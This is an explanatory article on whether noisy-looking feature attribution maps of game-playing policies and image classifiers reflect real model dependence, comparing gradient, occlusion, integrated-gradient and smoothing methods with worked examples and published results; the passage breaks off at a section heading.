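# Feature attributions that look random: whether a policy depends on the inputs they mark, and how to test it

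## Attribution maps, policies and what "looks random" means

An attribution map gives each part of a model's input a score for how much that part contributed to one of the model's outputs. Many researchers call it a saliency map. For an image model, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, they are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Researchers first used attribution maps mainly on image classifiers and later applied them to policies, which are models that choose actions, such as a network that plays a video game or drives a robot arm.

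Attribution maps of policies often give high scores to inputs that seem irrelevant to a person who knows the task, such as a patch of sky, scattered background pixels or a comma. "Random-looking" here means that apparent irrelevance. It has little to do with statistical randomness, since repeating the same gradient calculation on the same frame gives the same map. Either the policy depends on those inputs, which would be worth knowing before anyone relies on the policy, or the scores reflect the attribution formula more than the policy.

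### What a policy outputs, and which output a map explains

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the standard definition: a policy maps each state that the agent observes to a probability for each available action. A neural network usually gets there in two steps. It computes one raw number per action, the logit u, and then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

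π(a | s) = exp(u_a) / Σ_b exp(u_b)

Many networks also output a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come. The networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) are typical. They combined an 80-by-80 greyscale frame from an Atari game with a memory of earlier frames, and output a logit for each of the n actions and a single value estimate.

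An attribution map must be labeled with the output it explains. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the policy and for the value estimate. Late in training, the policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while the value map highlighted the top left corner of the wall, where a tunnel through the bricks leads to more points. Anyone who mistook the value map for the policy map would see weight on bricks that have no obvious bearing on where the paddle should go next.

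An attribution map also depends on whether it explains logits or probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw class scores to generate images typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a pixel that shifts all the logits equally gets weight in a logit map without affecting what the policy does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one remedy, SARFA, which weights an input by how much disturbing it changes the explained action's score without changing the other actions' scores. The first item on the reporting checklist in Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is to state the model and the exact number the map breaks down, whether a logit,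 a probability or a loss.

An input can explain an agent's action without explaining what happens afterwards. Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs and comes to a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally long. The sign explains why the vehicle turns right, but not how far it travels.

### How the common methods score an input

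Write f for the chosen output and x for the input, with elements x_i. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient map for image classifiers by treating the network, close to the given image, as if it were linear, and reading off the size of each coefficient:

G_i = | ∂f(x) / ∂x_i |

For a colour image, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which is a large part of its appeal. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. The gradient describes only very small changes, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the pixel went dark.

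Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, bring in a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradient on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They report that computing the scores takes 20 to 300 calls to the network in practice. The split among pixels depends on the baseline.

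Occlusion needs no gradients. It overwrites a patch p of the input with some replacement value, often a grey square, and records the change:

O_p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Greydanus and colleagues disliked the grey square, because a constant colour brings new edges and a new colour into the picture. They blurred instead. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft round mask, close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fading to 0 a few pixels away. The disturbed frame is

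Φ(i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

with the multiplication pixel by pixel, and the score for that location is half the squared distance between the logits before and after:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖ u(I) − u(Φ(i, j)) ‖²

They evaluated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, about 256 locations for an 80-by-80 frame, and filled in the rest.

The blur map is computed from logits, which Greydanus and colleagues chose because the maps came out sharper. It therefore has the weakness described above. If a blur raises all six logits by 1, S is 3 even though the policy has not changed. The method also blurs only the current frame. A network with memory still holds the ball's earlier positions when the ball is blurred, so a low score for the ball is weak evidence that the policy ignores it.

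Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. If the vehicle at the junction follows the direction on the sign, and picks a turn at random when it has no direction, then by Beechey and colleagues' arithmetic the direction scores 0.5 and the printed distance scores 0. Together, these scores account for the rise in the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1.

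### One saturated unit, by hand

These methods can disagree completely about the same input, and a single unit is enough to show it. Sundararajan and colleagues use

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Engineers say that the unit has saturated.

At x = 2, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1. Slightly larger or smaller values of x also give 1, so the gradient is 0 and the gradient map does not mark this input. Occlusion sets x to 0, where f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the occlusion score is 1 − 0 = 1, the whole output. Integrated gradients from the same baseline also give 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 2 × ½ = 1.

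The reverse disagreement is just as easy to build. We can add another input, x₂, that contributes only 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂) to the output, and set x₂ to 2 as well. The slope with respect to x₂ is then 10 · cos(2000), about −3.7, but no change to x₂ can move the output by more than 0.02.

| Input | Gradient map | Occlusion (set to 0) | Integrated gradients (from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, the saturated unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
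| x₂, the ripple | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

If x₁ were the brightness of the ball in Pong and x₂ a pixel of empty background, the gradient map would show the ball as dark and the background pixel as bright. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input would dim the background pixel, but it would not brighten the ball unless the noise were large enough to move x₁ onto the slope. Occlusion does highlight the ball, but the ball's score depends on the replacement value. If x₁ is replaced with 1.5 instead of 0, its occlusion score is 0 too.

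The display can also mislead. Software commonly rescales a map so that its highest score gets full brightness, so even a map whose scores are all negligible has a bright spot. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report any rescaling, clipping or smoothing.

### Plausible and faithful

Whether an attribution map looks sensible is a separate question from whether it is right about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) established the terms most of the field now uses for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In practice, an attribution map is faithful to the extent that its scores predict what the model does when its inputs change.

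Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". They give the fictional example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because nicer-looking highlights would signal a correct answer. But the highlights would reflect nothing of how the model decided, so explanations can look good and be useful without being faithful.

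The same argument applies to maps that look random. "Looks random" is a judgement about plausibility, so it cannot prove that a map is unfaithful, just as a heatmap centred on the ball cannot prove that the policy tracks the ball. An odd-looking map is still a reason to run a test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, likewise treats visual inspection as insufficient. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write that people usually look at a handful of frames from a game-playing agent and interpret its strategy from them, and warn that this encourages storytelling after the fact. They add up the scores over whole objects to get steadier numbers, but write that even these totals cannot establish on their own that a policy uses a feature, so they combine them with measurements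 of behaviour.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail in some cases, since any explanation simplifies, and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than pass or fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers use proxies with different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

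### Where a random-looking map can come from

Greydanus and colleagues offer a good case to think with. Their agent for the car-racing game Enduro never reached human scores. Its policy map put weight on the distant mountains and missed the car that it needed to avoid. They suggested that the mountains served as a navigation anchor. That may be so, but a picture like this one has several possible sources:

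- The attribution method produced it. Blurring the mountains might shift all the logits together, for example, and leave every action as likely as before.
- The policy is sensitive to a change that never occurs in practice. The game never draws half-blurred mountains, so the network's reaction to them could be real and still make no difference to any race.
- The policy uses a predictive pattern that people cannot see, perhaps a shift of a pixel or two in the skyline that goes with a bend in the road. When a very small input change can reverse such a pattern, researchers speak of a non-robust feature.
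- The policy uses a memorised cue. If training races always unfolded in the same way, the position of the mountains could mark which move comes next. Beylier and colleagues recall an image classifier that relied on a label printed at the bottom of the picture and not on the object in it.
- The observer does not know what the input encodes. In some versions of the platform game CoinRun, two small grey squares in the top left corner of the frame give the character's horizontal and vertical speed by their shade. Weight on them looks like a glitch to anyone who has not read the documentation.

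More than one of these can be true of the same map. A memorised cue calls for retraining the policy and a method artifact calls for changing the method, but the two are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of distinguished between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method and the side effects of disturbing the data, so they turned to axioms. Axioms can establish what a score means, but not whether a particular policy depends on the mountains.

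Researchers who distrust the maps think most of the noise comes from the attribution method and expect it to shrink as methods improve. Others think that models use patterns people cannot see, so an odd map may be accurate. A third view is that whether a policy depends on a pixel is undefined until someone specifies what the pixel would change to.

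## The view that the noise comes from the attribution method

People who blame the attribution method usually have the gradient map in mind, which is often the most speckled kind, with bright pixels scattered over grass, sky and walls. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) offered two explanations for the speckle in maps of image classifiers. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. They wrote that nobody could tell in advance which was right, and pursued the second. They conjectured that the gradient changes so abruptly between near-identical images that its value at any one image means little.

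### Why gradients jump between nearby inputs

Many image networks are built from ReLU units, so their output is piecewise linear. While the same units stay on, meaning above zero, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the input) is constant. It jumps when a unit switches on or off, and a deep network can have a huge number of these switching points.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied jumps in the gradient of a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They gave it random weights and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

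They explained this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for input A, half are on for input B, and a quarter are on for both. Then a unit that is on for A has a one-in-two chance of being on for B, and a path through L layers that is open for A has only a 1/2^L chance of being open for B. Since the weights are random, only the shared paths make the two gradients alike, so their correlation is

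correlation = 1 / 2^L

At 10 layers the correlation is about 0.001. It is much higher in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For one such network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 when each layer's contribution was scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 without the scaling.

We can't conclude much about trained networks from the theorem. It holds before training starts, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to decrease during training. It also assumes that only a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, whereas two images that look identical would normally turn on almost the same set of units. And it compares gradients between inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map.

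Smilkov and colleagues studied a trained classifier. They moved an image in small steps toward a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the gradient for a single pixel as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image. This fraction varied widely, although the network classified the image correctly at every step. The importance a gradient map assigned to that pixel would therefore have depended on the step at which it was drawn.

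### Averaging the jumps away

The remedy in SmoothGrad is to make n noisy copies of the input, compute the gradient for each, and average:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

For the ripple from the previous section, 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂), averaging over infinitely many noisy copies multiplies the slope of −3.7 by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.003, this factor is about 0.01, so the slope shrinks to about −0.04. With only 50 copies, the average is typically off by about 1 in either direction, so some of the speckle remains.

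Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth for a correct map. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, which is evidence that they are plausible. They acknowledged that the maps might look sharper for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Beylier and colleagues later applied SmoothGrad to game-playing agents, using 20 copies to explain the activity of a layer inside their networks.

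A smoothed map may also explain a different model from the original. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of the original model blurred with Gaussian noise. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Someone who wants to know how the output responds to visible changes may prefer the blurred model, but a clean map of it doesn't show that the original ignores the pixels that smoothing darkened.

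Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give the most general argument that gradients exaggerate. Think of the output, as one pixel's brightness varies, as a sum of waves. Taking the derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, so a wave that is ten times as fast gets ten times the weight even if it moves the output no further. Adding noise damps the fast waves. When the squared gradients are averaged over noisy copies, a wave of frequency ω therefore gets a weight proportional to

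ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

which peaks at a frequency of about 0.11/σ. Doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that two noise levels can produce contradictory maps of the same image, and warned against adjusting the setting until the map looks as expected. So their analysis supports the complaint about gradients, but it also means that SmoothGrad has no neutral setting.

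### Speckle from pooling layers

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, made the most detailed case against the gradient map. They measured its high-frequency content, which is large when scores change sharply from one pixel to the next. They computed maps for 1,000 images and took the Fourier transform of each map, which splits it into coarse and fine patterns. They averaged the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness, across all directions, and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. The line slopes steeply downward for a smooth map and is nearly flat for a speckled one.

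Methods that use gradients produced more speckle than methods that only change the input and watch the output. To find the source, Muzellec and colleagues traced the gradient backwards, layer by layer, through ResNet50, a common image classifier. The speckle increased sharply at the layers that shrink the image.

Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small block and discarding the rest. Suppose a block holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Only the 0.9 goes forward, so on the way back it receives the whole gradient and the other three receive zero. Repeated across the image, this pattern leaves a checkerboard. Average-pooling would give each value a quarter of the gradient, and when Muzellec and colleagues used it in place of max-pooling, the speckle dropped. Striding, in which a layer skips positions as it moves across the image, adds to the speckle. In a second network,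 VGG16, max-pooling that moved one position at a time produced less speckle than max-pooling that moved two, while moving four made little further difference.

They then repeated the measurement on an untrained ResNet50. The amount of speckle rose at the same layers and by similar amounts, so this much speckle can appear without any learned pattern behind it. However, the slope measures only how much speckle there is, and in a trained network the same amount could still fall on pixels that matter. The checkerboard also describes max-pooling correctly, since a tiny change to the 0.8 would not change the output.

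If the speckle carried information about how the network responds, removing it should make the gradient worse at predicting that response. Muzellec and colleagues tested this directly. A gradient predicts that a small change ε will move the output from f(x) to about f(x) + ε · ∇f(x). They removed everything finer than a cut-off c from the gradient and measured the error of the prediction:

ζ(x, c) = ‖ f(x + ε) − ( f(x) + ε · ∇_c f(x) ) ‖

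They divided this by the error of the unfiltered gradient, and lowered the cut-off from 224, which removes nothing, to 5, which leaves only the coarsest patterns. Even heavily filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the full gradient. Three controls did much worse: a gradient of all zeros, a gradient with shuffled values, and uniform noise. The all-zero gradient has no speckle either, so smoothness alone cannot explain the good predictions.

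This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, but how strongly it supports the view depends on the change ε. The prediction is the sum, over all pixels, of the change in each pixel times its gradient. If ε varies smoothly across the image, the contributions from positive and negative specks cancel out, and filtering doesn't make the prediction worse. If ε alternates from pixel to pixel in step with the specks, as someone trying to fool the network would want, their contributions add up and the filtered gradient fails to predict the response.

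### What filtering does to the scores

Muzellec and colleagues turned the finding into a method called FORGrad, which filters the gradient before the rest of the attribution calculation. They chose a cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method by maximising a faithfulness score on 1,280 images, and reported scores on a different 1,280. The score is high when adding the pixels with the highest attributions to a blank image raises the output quickly and removing them from the real image lowers it quickly. The table gives the scores before and after filtering for two convolutional classifiers (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer. SquareGrad is a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients.

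| Attribution method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

On ResNet50, filtered SmoothGrad came close to the best method that doesn't use gradients, which scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds per 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad. The gains elsewhere were mostly smaller, and integrated gradients got worse on ConvNeXt. Muzellec and colleagues suggested that transformers, which have no max-pooling, may have a different source of noise.

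Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same kind of score that they reported, so some improvement was to be expected. The size of the gain also depends on what fills the removed pixels. When they used random noise instead of zeros, the gain for the plain gradient map held up (0.17 to 0.28), but the gain for SmoothGrad shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

A second measure, μFidelity, hardly changed. It tests whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the output most when those pixels have high scores. Muzellec and colleagues suspected that μFidelity is biased towards speckled maps, so they ran a control. They made 1,000 maps with one soft blob in a random place, and another 1,000 with the blob's pixels scattered over the whole image. None of these maps contained any information about the network.

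| Map | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Real gradient map | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Scattering the pixels of a meaningless map more than doubled its μFidelity, bringing it most of the way to the real map's. The faithfulness score also favored scattered maps, though only slightly, so its bias can't explain why smoother maps gained. Other groups should probably run this control before comparing a smooth map with a speckled one.

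*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticizes FORGrad for using the same cut-off for every image and for only being able to suppress fine detail. If a policy depended on a ball two pixels wide, a filter tuned on photographs of large objects might well erase the ball from the attribution map.

### Gradients that mark an empty block

Speckle isn't the only complaint. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task than pixels with small ones. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top k percent and one that kept only the bottom k percent. They then trained a fresh network on each and compared the accuracies:

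DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k) − PredPower(bottom k)

PredPower is the fresh network's accuracy on test images cut down in the same way. A positive difference means the gradient ranks useful pixels higher. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On small pictures of clothing, the rankings from similar networks did no better than random ones. For standard ResNets on two datasets of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40 percent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Networks trained adversarially, on images altered to fool them, had positive differences on all four datasets. The comparison shows which pixels a new network can learn from, which may not be the pixels the original network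 used.

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image stacks two blocks: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a meaningless line pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Standard networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block left nearly every prediction unchanged. Yet the networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

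Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where *other* images have their digit, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they built a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradient maps of standard networks then marked the digit and not the other block.

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand. Take ten inputs, and let one of the first five be +1 or −1, depending on the class, while all the others are 0. The function

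f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

gets every case right. If x₃ is 1, the output is 1, and the gradient is 1 at all five positions, four of which are empty. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution with this pattern: equal gradients wherever the signal could have been, and zero where it never appears. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the same ten-input task, also gave equal weight to the five positions.

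The gradient is correct here, because the output would change if a 1 appeared in an empty position. But it is a mistake to read the gradient as a list of what produced this particular output. For the same reason, a policy trained on a game where enemies can come from any direction could have large gradients over empty sky, which would look like noise to a person viewing the map.

### Noise that is already in the network

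Results on BlockMNIST are also the main difficulty for the view that the method alone causes the noise. When Shah and colleagues adversarially trained networks on the original dataset, in which the digit moves between the blocks, the gradient maps marked only the digit. The attribution formula was the same, so the difference must lie in the networks. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar result with integrated gradients. A standard BlockMNIST network had 99.17 percent accuracy and substantial leakage. Editing the network with a single cleaned-up example markedly reduced the leakage, with comparable or higher accuracy.

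Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, had already argued that the network itself causes part of the noise. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if at least one unit is on in every layer between that pixel and the output. So a speckled background in the saliency map means that the network passed background signals forward instead of filtering them out.

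They first replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. Accuracy barely changed, but the gradient map still showed weight on the patch. For their numerical comparison, they used the same patch in every image, which makes the result harder to interpret. Training on an unchanging patch does not teach a network to ignore changes in it, so the weight could correctly reflect how the output would respond if the patch were altered.

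Kim and colleagues next marked which parts of 100 images were object and which were background, then switched off the network's internal signals from each in random order. Losing the object signals hurt the correct class much more than losing the background signals. Yet when they looked at the internal signals, the network seemed to pass on background about as readily as object. They left it to others to measure how often this happens. They also traced gradients back from the output and saw small values in the background grow from layer to layer.

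Their remedy, RectGrad, cuts off weak contributions at every layer on the way back. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient that has reached it. The gradient continues only if their product exceeds a threshold τ:

R_new = R if a · R > τ, and 0 otherwise

In most of their comparisons, they set τ to let through only the top 2 percent of units in each layer. To test the method, they replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy, where a lower score is better. RectGrad scored 0.338, the plain gradient map 0.446 and a random ranking 0.444, so by this measure the gradient map was no better than a random ranking. RectGrad's clean maps depend on the assumption that weak contributions don't matter, but many weak contributions could still add up to a decision. Kim and colleagues wrote that their results do not mean that all the noise falls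 on irrelevant features.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make a more theoretical version of the objection in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, a speckled gradient is a sign that the network's own output changes sharply. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded the corner of the ReLU. Rounder corners gave smoother plain gradient maps across three image collections and ten training runs for each setting. They conclude that smoothing a map after training opens an "explanation gap" between the map and the network that people actually use.

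Mehrpanah et al. and Muzellec et al. both trace the speckle to the network's design, but they disagree about whether the sharp changes that come from that design count as something the network relies on. The rounded-ReLU experiment shows that sharp changes cause speckle, though it doesn't show that the network needs them to get its answers right.

### How much of the noise this explains

In late 2025, Bacha and George wrote in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the method. They then applied SmoothGrad to get readable maps. The network's design was also clearly visible in their maps. Their vision transformer cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the same grid appeared in its maps.

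Some of the speckle is unnecessary for predicting the output. Muzellec and colleagues removed the fine detail from the gradient and lost little accuracy in predicting how the network would respond, and an untrained network produces a similar amount of speckle. Isolated bright pixels in the gradient map of a convolutional policy are therefore not enough to show that the policy uses those pixels. But nobody has shown that *all* of the speckle is unnecessary. A filter that works on average can still remove the few specks that matter, and a test that makes only smooth changes to the input would miss them.

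The argument about speckle also does not cover every random-looking map. The weight on the mountains in Enduro came from blurring patches of the screen, without gradients, and it formed a broad region that a filter for fine detail would not remove.

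## The view that models use real patterns people cannot see

The network might really depend on the scattered pixels that a speckled map marks. The SmoothGrad paper raised this possibility and then set it aside. The main evidence for it comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations work because they change faint patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as defects of the network. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

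If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faithful attribution map will often mark pixels that look irrelevant. They concluded that, as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They cited SmoothGrad as a method that hides predictive patterns by making explanations tidier. In their view, anyone who wants readable explanations has to train the model differently.

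### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ from some allowed set, such as all changes below a certain total size:

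E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the worst allowed changes turn its average agreement with the label negative.

A real pattern that people cannot see is easy to construct. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, like the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Every value is shifted by 0.02, up for one class and down for the other, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. Guessing the class from a single value is then right 50.8 percent of the time, but guessing from the sum of all 3,072 values is right 87 percent of the time, because the shifts add up faster than the noise. If an adversary moves every value by 0.04 in the opposite direction, the accuracy of guessing from the sum falls to 13 percent, and nobody would see the change under noise 25 times as large.

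The gradient of this sum is the same at every pixel. If a classifier used the sum, its attribution map would correctly give pixels in the sky as much weight as pixels on the dog.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the model can use any feature that helps it predict. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst allowed change to the input, which penalises the model for using features that such a change can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a simplified problem with two Gaussian classes, that adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class average to the other. This is consistent with the cleaner attribution maps that adversarially trained networks tend to produce.

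But this view can't explain every case where adversarial training produces cleaner maps. The meaningless block in BlockMNIST contained no predictive pattern, visible or invisible, yet adversarial training removed it from the maps too.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else could teach a network the right classes. They took a normally trained classifier and, for each training image x, picked a target class t. They then searched for a nearly identical image that the classifier would assign to t:

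x_adv = the x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, each can change by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels. They labelled the altered image t and added it to the new training set. To a person, the set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

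They chose the target class t in two ways. In one version t was random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, t was always the next class in the list, so every altered dog had the label "frog". They trained new networks from scratch on each set and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

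| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These results come from the standard networks of 2019, and how far they are above chance, about 10 percent, matters more than the exact figures. The 43.7 percent result is lower but is stronger evidence, because the visible content in that training set predicted the label perfectly, with all dogs labeled "frog". A network that learned this rule would call the dogs in the test set frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network did much better than that, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint alterations.

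Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 85.4 percent on normal test images and 48.2 percent under a mild attack that reduced a normally trained network to 4.5 percent. So the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training procedure.

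### Leaked visible features and plain bugs

A change that pushes an image of a dog towards the label "frog" might add faint traces of a frog's visible features, such as a little green. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy in the random-target experiment. This leakage is much less of a problem for the next-class version, where any trace of a frog would have to outweigh a whole visible dog.

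*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs alterations that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on the altered examples can't learn the classes from these alterations, which reflect quirks of a single network rather than any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such cases exist, but replied that useful non-robust features are enough on their own to keep networks vulnerable.

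How common the quirks are became clearer in January 2026, when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured their share. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. Then they compared the averaged output for the original image with the output for the altered one:

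JSΔ = distance between the two outputs / typical distance between clean images of the two classes

Here "distance" is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs change as if someone had swapped the picture for one of the other class. A score near 0 means only the attacked network's output changes, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 depended heavily on how much the attacker could change each pixel value.

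| Largest change per value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Attacks that score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with the next class as the target. When they built the same training sets from alterations that don't affect other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about chance. The 2019 result therefore replicates only with alterations that also affect other networks.

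The table weakens the case for reading a gradient map as a list of hidden patterns. A gradient describes how the output responds to the smallest input changes, which is where bugs are most common. If a bug makes the output depend on a pixel, a map that marks the pixel is correct, even though no pattern in the data lies behind that dependence. A random-looking map can therefore be faithful without showing anything that helps the model do its task.

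Crawford and colleagues found a second difference that is easy to check. They altered both kinds of image with the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training the network. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false class 95 percent of the time, while the bugs reverted to the true class about 86 percent of the time. Someone with an odd attribution map could likewise shift the image slightly and see whether the network still reacts to the marked object.

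### Five percent of the pixels

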